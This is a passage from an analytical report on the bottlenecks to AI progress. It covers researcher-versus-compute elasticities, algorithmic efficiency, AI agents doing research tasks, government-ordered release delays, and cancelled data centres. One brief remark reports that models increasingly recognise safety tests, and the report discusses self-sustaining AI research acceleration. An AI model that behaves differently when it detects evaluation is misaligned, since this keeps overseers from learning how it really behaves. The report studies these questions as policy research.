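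Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from cloud rental rates.

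Their method relies on the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. A company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio the same. For research compute $K$, researchers $H$, wage $w$ and compute price $r$, the relationship is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}.$$

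This gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by one per cent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per researcher. On this estimate, researchers and compute are good substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

But a method that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments of nearly frontier size instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments is

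$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T},$$

where $T$ is training compute and $x$ reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial a thousandth the size of the full training run gives a reliable answer, $x$ is 1,000.

Suppose a laboratory's research compute and training compute both grow tenfold. In the first model, its researchers have ten times as much compute to work with. In the second, they can run only as many experiments as before, because each one is ten times as large. If the staff has also doubled, each researcher can run half as many.

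The price trend also reverses. If the price of compute halves while the frontier training run grows fourfold, one frontier-sized experiment costs twice as much. Companies that keep paying for something as it gets more expensive probably have no good replacement for it. In the second model, the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

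Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the result, which is some evidence against the first estimate, because it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input. But the second estimate is also weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, where it cancels out, so the estimate depends on how headcounts responded to prices and reveals almost nothing about experiments.

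The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year, although the two figures may be based on different classifications of trial runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but could distort both if it changed over the decade.

### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

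The history of algorithms gives better evidence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to 21.7, but because the improvements overlap, together they saved only a factor of 7.9.

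Gundlach and colleagues then compared older and newer designs at several sizes. The main change in the period was from the LSTM, a network that processes text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

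They extended this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was less than the leading models used, and got the following breakdown.

| Source of improvement | Saving at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
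| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

Because these savings multiply, their shares have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88.$$

Changes that help more at larger scale accounted for 88 per cent of the explained gain. For a very small training run, the total gain over the same period might have been only about twentyfold. A developer whose compute stopped growing could therefore miss much of the benefit of new algorithms.

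The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Changing the measured difference in scaling by 25 per cent alters the exact figures, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. The study also ends in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

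These results only partly support Whitfill and Wu's second model. Even the small tests favoured the Transformer, so researchers could have chosen the right design without running a frontier-sized experiment, though they would have underestimated how good it was. A method that does worse in small tests but better in large ones poses a greater problem, because researchers would probably discard it before testing it at large scale.

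Researchers can reduce this danger by testing a method at several small sizes and projecting the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, better projections raise $x$, which gives more useful experiments from the same chips. Their model keeps $x$ constant, so it leaves out one of the main ways good researchers could relieve a shortage of compute. The most plausible answer lies between the two models. Experiments have to grow with the frontier, but more slowly, by an amount that depends partly on researchers' skill.

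### Data that researchers have to make

Data is also partly a product of research. People choose the text a model learns from, write examples, and build practice environments, which are simulated tasks where a program scores the model's attempts. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, but they cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by at most a factor of three. One newer collection's creators claimed a tenfold gain. Even a threefold gain would slightly exceed everything in the "everything else" row above. But better filtering is mostly a one-time gain, because a developer can remove the same bad text only once.

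Practice environments are a more promising source of continued growth, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design them. But OpenAI's coding agents completed only 29 per cent of their assignments to build environments for training and evaluating models, according to the technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). People therefore still do much of this work, so an apparent shortage of data can be a shortage of researchers.

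Better algorithms may also get more out of the data developers already have. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who attribute most past algorithmic progress to such improvements, which would make a data shortage less likely. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so its importance is hard to compare with that of chips or staff.

### How much of the work AI now does

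If research labour is scarce, AI systems that do research should relieve the shortage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely with the kind of work.

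| Task given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise since March may not come from better models. People also still supplied most of the main ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights.

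Choosing good experiments saves compute as well as labour. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. Models and human experts described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them all. Each attempt had 40 hours of compute on one H100. The study included 24 experts and eight tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

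Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, a 2.3-fold gain in experimental compute equals about seven months of growth. The compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the compute used, have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

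The tasks are easier to score than most frontier research, and no attempt used more than one chip at a time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had seen the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

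None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, and 92 per cent of them tuned or combined existing methods. The models' lack of invention is therefore weak evidence that people are more inventive. A task limited to forty hours on one chip may simply reward tuning.

AI does less well on tests of broader judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

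In August 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described a longer test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their budget for running models unspent. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging, but the agents' failure to change course is still a weakness in work that has no clear score.

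Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a result that people often cite as evidence of good AI judgement. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI adviser with that record would help researchers who are stuck but distract those who are already making good choices.

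OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. If both losses would hurt equally, and the elasticities for compute and staff stay constant, then

$$0.7^{\varepsilon_E} = 0.6^{\varepsilon_L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_E}{\varepsilon_L} = \frac{\ln 0.6}{\ln 0.7} \approx 1.4.$$

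One per cent more compute would then be worth about 1.4 times as much to these teams as one per cent more staff. The question was hypothetical, and a team that keeps its agents may find it easier to spare people. Still, as with the manager survey described earlier, rationing doesn't distort the answers. They suggest that at OpenAI compute matters somewhat more than people, though people still matter a great deal.

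### From faster work to faster progress

Researchers who finish tasks faster don't necessarily make AI progress faster, because some of the extra tasks may not be worth much. For example, an engineer can now build a dashboard in an afternoon that nobody would have requested when it took a week. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

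Even the lower answers may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. In February, METR reported selection problems in its later controlled trial and proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

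In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that Claude made their output about four times as large. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain behind the fourfold estimate was somewhat lower too.

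Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate to test whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Let $q$ be the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point. Their condition is then approximately

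$$q \times 6.5 \times \frac{g_A}{g_R} > 1.$$

The 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by one natural-log unit, or about 2.7-fold. The fraction compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, with the growth of research effort, $g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the fraction equals 1 and $q$ must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

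To estimate the actual value, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, then

$$q = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09.$$

A gain of about 9 per cent per point is below the threshold, and even that estimate is probably too high, because faster staff are only one part of research effort. If productivity had only doubled, as in the higher answers to METR's survey, $q$ would be about 4 per cent.

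But the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. With that figure, $g_A/g_R$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the gain of 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation's central estimate is against such acceleration, but it is too uncertain to rule it out.

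An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and AI can speed up research considerably without reaching the threshold. METR's November investigation of Anthropic, described earlier, suggests that this has happened. It estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI is therefore probably relieving the shortage of research labour quickly, which supports the view that the shortage mattered but makes it less likely to last.

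### Chips that aren't doing research

Developers also lose computing between buying a chip and getting a useful result from it, first because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from its hardware. By late 2025, it had cut this to weeks.

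The idle share of chips looks enormous mainly because supply grows so fast that much of it is always new. A constant installation time of three months delays the use of every chip by three months but doesn't slow the growth of computing capacity. Cutting it to three weeks would give a one-time gain of a little over two months.

Failures can stop chips that are already installed. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced it to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. One incident is little evidence of how much computing time failures waste in a year, but it suggests that AI can shorten the interruptions.

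Chips that are running may also do less work than they could. In Epoch AI's tests, they reached 65 per cent of their rated calculation speed. Raising that to 100 per cent would increase output by about 54 per cent, which a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would gain in less than four months anyway. Research workloads may be less efficient, but their room for improvement is also limited. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a process that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve only twofold. Poor utilisation can therefore delay a developer by several months, but fixing it can't sustain rapid growth for years.

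Selling compute to customers takes it away from research more directly. Ten of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned this tradeoff, and one guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If a developer's experimental compute grows fourfold a year, moving a fifth of it to customers would set it back by about two months. But customers' payments help buy the next chips, and financial pressure to release models also came up in ten interviews.

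Competition for chips has not yet reduced the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI. That number reached its highest recorded level in August 2026, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr (2026), although OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown considerably. Research agents now compete with experiments for chips too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1 per cent or less.

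The loss from coordinating people is the least known of these losses. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it, and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic does not give the share of project time that review takes, but if it is a fifth, even instant coding can make a project at most five times as fast.

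None of these studies measures how long an idea waits for a decision, a reviewer or a free block of chips, or how often two teams do the same work. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers, and for the computing that each area of research uses. Those figures would help estimate elasticities, but they would not show waiting times. METR examined possible bottlenecks inside Anthropic and found none that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version.

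## The case that safety measures and politics set the pace

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two finished models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. A shortage of chips makes a model slow or expensive to use, but an official order can make it unavailable overnight. Money also helps less with political limits than physical ones, because a developer can pay extra to get a gas turbine early but can't pay a regulator to decide faster.

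Safety and politics slow AI through four channels, which act on different stages of the work.

| Channel | Stage it slows | Must research on the next model wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own testing and restricted releases | Release to customers | Usually not |
| Government requests, laws and lawsuits | Mostly release so far, though a law or court order could stop training | Only if the rule covers training or internal use |
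| Failures that make a system unfit for some uses | Adoption and sales | No, but lower sales leave less money for it |
| Public opposition to data centres | Construction, and therefore computing capacity some years later | Not at first |

### How long a finished model waits

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills, only to selected partners, according to The Information. The programme, Project Glasswing, later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Defense One, 2026). No public figure shows how many days the restriction delayed a public release. But by June Anthropic had released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so withholding Mythos Preview evidently did not stop work on other models.

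The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is easier to measure. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public got it on 9 July, 13 days later. OpenAI had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its safeguards, so the total wait was longer than 13 days, but there is no public date for when the model was otherwise ready. We also can't attribute all 13 days to the government, because OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch.

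OpenAI spent very little on the computing it used to attack its own model. Fortune (2026) reported that the attacks used 700,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). At $2.40 an hour, the highest H100 rent that Patel cited, that comes to about $1.7 million. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in the Colossus 1 data centre could do the work in under two and a half hours. If OpenAI used newer chips, both figures would be a few times higher, but still trivial for a company of its size.

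These tests are only part of safety work, and there is no good public measurement of the share of staff or computing that frontier developers devote to all safety work. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish a breakdown of their research spending, but the proposed breakdown has no separate line for safety.

The earlier table of one-off losses at least gives a sense of scale. At fourfold yearly growth, safety work that took a tenth of a developer's computing power would set the developer back about a month, and a fifth would set it back about two months. These estimates leave out any gains in capability from safety work, which makes them too pessimistic, since finding a model's errors is a step towards fixing them. They also leave out the time researchers spend on safety work.

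Whether a 13-day wait adds up over time depends on whether research continues during the tests. OpenAI's latest major releases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, came about two months apart, so stopping research for 13 days each time would make every cycle about a fifth longer.

Recent events suggest that research continues despite restrictions. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic began around October 2025 and spans both Project Glasswing and the June suspension. Anthropic might have sped up even more without restrictions, but the speed-up is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety was the company's tightest limit.

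Testing could become more expensive because models increasingly recognise tests, and developers may need longer or more realistic ones to learn the same amount. Some safeguards also use inference compute every time a customer uses the model. OpenAI, for example, uses a larger model to review higher-risk GPT-5.6 conversations and withhold answers that break the company's rules. That compute could otherwise serve other customers, though the amount is not public.

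### Government requests and the lead over China

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that told agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Political infighting over how strict and mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order by weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Later in June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive. The government eased those restrictions around the start of July, DW reported, so they lasted at most about five weeks.

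OpenAI was the first American company that the US government asked to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. The Commerce Department approved the public launch after a government testing centre ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, but there were still no binding standards for such releases. The lack of a known standard is itself a burden, because a developer can't plan its launch around the test.

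OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making such delays routine, because they kept the best tools from companies and from people who defend computer systems. Defense One gives some support to the point about defenders, citing an official's account that the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weak points, had lost access to Mythos. But OpenAI was fairly positive about the tests themselves. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said the company had made "many changes" after talking with officials.

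A 13-day delay reduces the United States' lead over China in what customers can use, but not in what the laboratories have built. Opponents of such restrictions often argue that the country would lose its lead, but the delay is roughly a tenth of the four-month gap that Epoch AI found between the best closed and open-weight models. Restricted releases may even protect the lead a little, since Chinese developers can't easily distill a model they can't reach.

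The argument is stronger for data centres. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay it fell to fifth, with Finland, Canada and India also ahead of it. They caution that the model relies on many contestable assumptions. Their ranking also concerns where a new data centre would earn most. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing, so a year's delay would lose it new projects long before it lost the lead.

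### The cryptography request and the lawsuit

Most restrictions in 2026 concerned the release of models, but the dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret, was about research. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use. The NSA and two other government bodies judged that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

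The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions about this, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, published by OpenAI, the two companies announced no pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were keeping their methods secret. AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

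Even a full suspension would have covered only one field of mathematics and would not have restricted the training of new models. Two less prominent parts of the statement could affect the pace of AI more. The companies are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, and safeguards that wrongly refuse requests would slow their own researchers. They are also moving their systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which takes engineers away from other work. Neither effect has a published estimate.

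On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

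The plaintiffs want safety to become the binding constraint. They could accept that present testing adds about two weeks and reply that two weeks is far too little. If they won, the order would halt the companies it covered rather than slow them, and more chips or power would not help. So far the suit has caused no known delay. It is hard to compare an unlikely but total halt with a certain delay of two weeks, and which one ranks higher depends on the measure used.

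### Failures limit use more than invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that inventing an AI method and putting it to use are separate processes with different speeds. In high-stakes work, users need good evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it, so AI use spreads slowly there even if the technology improves quickly. Cunningham and colleagues agree, and think political and regulatory constraints could slow AI deployment substantially even if AI research accelerated.

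In one example, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. A week later it was still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

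Waymo was banned from freeways after a few strange failures, despite its good average record. The rest of its service kept running, and there is no public estimate of how many rides it lost. Waymo's engineers can keep improving the software, but they will collect less freeway driving data to learn from.

Invention and use are more closely linked for AI than for most technologies, because sales of one model help pay for the next. Failures that reduce sales will therefore eventually reduce research. People in a laboratory that uses AI for research also have to trust it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could lead laboratories to keep employing people for research that AI was able to do. A safety rule about internal use, or a run of serious mistakes by research agents, could therefore slow invention directly.

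These links also support the reply that safety work can speed progress up. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. If customers will pay more for a reliable model, testing pays back some or all of its cost. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day more than the one it replaces, and that its successor will arrive 60 days after it is ready. Thirteen days of testing cost

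$$13 \times 10 = 130$$

million dollars. The tested model then has 47 days on sale, so the testing pays for itself if better reliability brings in another $130/47$, or about $2.8 million a day. The developer therefore needs an extra gain of 28 per cent on top of the $10 million improvement.

Nobody has measured whether safety testing achieves this. According to Axios, some early users thought Anthropic's Fable had more raw intelligence but found GPT-5.6 more reliable for regular tasks. That suggests customers value reliability, but it doesn't show that the extra 13 days contributed to it. The effect probably also varies by type of failure. Fixing an agent that deletes files helps almost every customer, while a safeguard against biological weapons protects the public but gives an ordinary customer little reason to pay more.

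### Counting cancelled data centres

Public opposition acts at an earlier stage than any of these, because it stops buildings that would have held future chips. *The Economist* reported that at least 20 US projects were cancelled in early 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. Most other counts are higher, partly because they use broader definitions.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* combines projects that local opposition blocked with those it only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's figures for the following quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the company Carbon Direct, includes stalled projects but leaves out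 those that failed for other reasons, such as grid problems. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports the firm Relae's count of projects that community pushback stopped.

| Count | Period | Outcomes included | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
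| Data Center Watch, from TechSpot | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Relae, from McLaren | Third quarter of 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap News attributes about $130 billion of its total to the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months. It considers its total an undercount because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. The trend is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Relae counted 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier, but Data Center Watch's figures show that disruption roughly halved between the first and second quarters.

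Gutierrez gives the best breakdown of what happened to the 46 projects. Developers withdrew 20 before a formal vote, and 14 stalled. Officials formally denied seven, developers revised three, and zoning bans stopped three. These add up to 47, so one project was probably counted twice. Electrical capacity was disclosed for only 15 projects, about 8.2 gigawatts in total.

Local approval of a data centre doesn't always last. The council of Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data centre in 2023, but voters removed all four members who had supported it, and the new council reversed the decision. In Peculiar, Missouri, the same officials who had approved a project voted unanimously six months later to remove data centres from the town's zoning code.

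The opposite also happens. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new projects, usually to give officials time to write rules. By late July, the Bipartisan Policy Center had identified 54 local moratoriums, and at least 15 states had considered a statewide one, S&P Global reported. *Before Breaking Ground*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists 42 local measures on data centres, of which 33 passed in 2026, six in 2025 and two in 2024.

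The legal force of such bans varies. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt one, and a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning powers. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the county repealed its ban after two weeks and the developer settled for $100,000 in legal fees. Another developer is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, over a planned 750-megawatt data centre. The developer says it has already spent more than $11 million on the project.

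In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoria as mostly irrelevant because the places covered had few serious projects. Maine's legislature, for example, had passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but the state had less than five megawatts planned. That argument is much weaker now. By October, Texas and New York had state-level moratoria. In November, Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Together these states have 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity.

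Most of the pauses promised in campaign speeches would affect only projects that have not started construction. They may also turn out weaker than promised, since a governor who wants the tax revenue has reason to grant exceptions. But public opposition is now widespread. In an August poll, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas opinion was roughly evenly split a year earlier, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

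### How many projects moved elsewhere

A cancelled project delays AI only if the developer doesn't build the same capacity elsewhere in time. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers often withdraw before a vote, then move to a friendlier place or submit a changed design. "The site still dies", they write, but the project goes elsewhere. They don't say how many developers replace the lost capacity in time, and none of the counts above tracks this.

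Google withdrew a project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the decisive vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a formal denial. Exponent (2025) examined an earlier Data Center Watch report and found that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects it listed as blocked or cancelled. The developers of those projects had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to one state's restrictions by choosing a neighbouring state with weaker ones, which is an argument for the national moratorium that some groups want.

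Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million over its life, and a one-year delay about $550 million. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million, less than the one-year delay. A developer that expects a long local fight should therefore accept much more expensive power at another site if it can open there a year sooner.

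Construction figures suggest that opposition has not stopped the industry, though they cover all data centres, not only those for AI. According to Cleanview, developers began building 8.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down 28 per cent from the record 11.7 gigawatts of the second. In October they began another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure ever, though three buildings, one of them in Texas despite the state's moratorium, accounted for about 35 per cent of it. The United States now has 58 gigawatts under construction and 65 operating.

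They also allow a rough upper limit on the delay. Cleanview estimates that data centres on which construction started this year will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Suppose that every project in Heatmap's $260 billion would otherwise have started this year, and that none moved. New construction would then have been 1.26 times as large. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have, making up the difference takes

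$$D = \frac{\ln 1.26}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.25$$

years, or three months. Allowing for the 40 per cent of projects that don't disclose their investment would raise the cancelled total to about $430 billion and the delay to nearly five months.

The real delay is probably much shorter. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, so many would have failed anyway. Some of the unbuilt buildings would also have stood partly empty while chips are scarce. But the calculation covers only one year. The delay stays at a few months if opposition removes the same share of projects every year, but keeps growing if that share keeps rising.

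The effects will also take time to appear. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the most speculative projects no earlier than 2028, so their steady forecast for the end of 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of this year's cancellations. No tracker counts projects that nobody proposed because a ban came first. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* describes a city council that banned data centres from a redevelopment area after a developer had only suggested a small one.

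Moving elsewhere is harder for a project that already has land, customers and a power plan. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico had drawn more than 7,000 public comments by March. The state then refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle issued a force majeure notice in October, a legal step that protects a company when events outside its control keep it from meeting a contract. Knuhtsen and colleagues think local opposition rarely kills a well-funded project of this size, but can add enough months to hearings and permits that it misses its deadlines. Going abroad doesn't always avoid local opposition either. Google recently halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

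## How quickly each limit gives way

Much of the disagreement over bottlenecks is about timing. Someone planning next year's training run must use chips and power plants that already exist or are nearly finished, while someone thinking about 2030 can assume that companies will build more. The tightest limit this year could therefore be irrelevant in five years. How fast a limit eases depends mainly on lead time, the time between ordering something and being able to use it.

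### What money can shorten

Most of the waits below come from Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The figure for transmission lines comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of how far training could scale by 2030, and the figure for medical AI comes from Bengio and colleagues.

| What the buyer waits for | Usual wait | Estimate from | What more money can do |
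|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Hours or days, if any are free | Epoch AI | Outbid other renters |
| Tens of thousands of new chips | About 6 months | Epoch AI | Outbid other buyers |
| Large data centre | 1–3 years | Epoch AI | A lot: xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days |
| Gas turbine or power-plant transformer | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | Buy a place in the queue, or use smaller engines |
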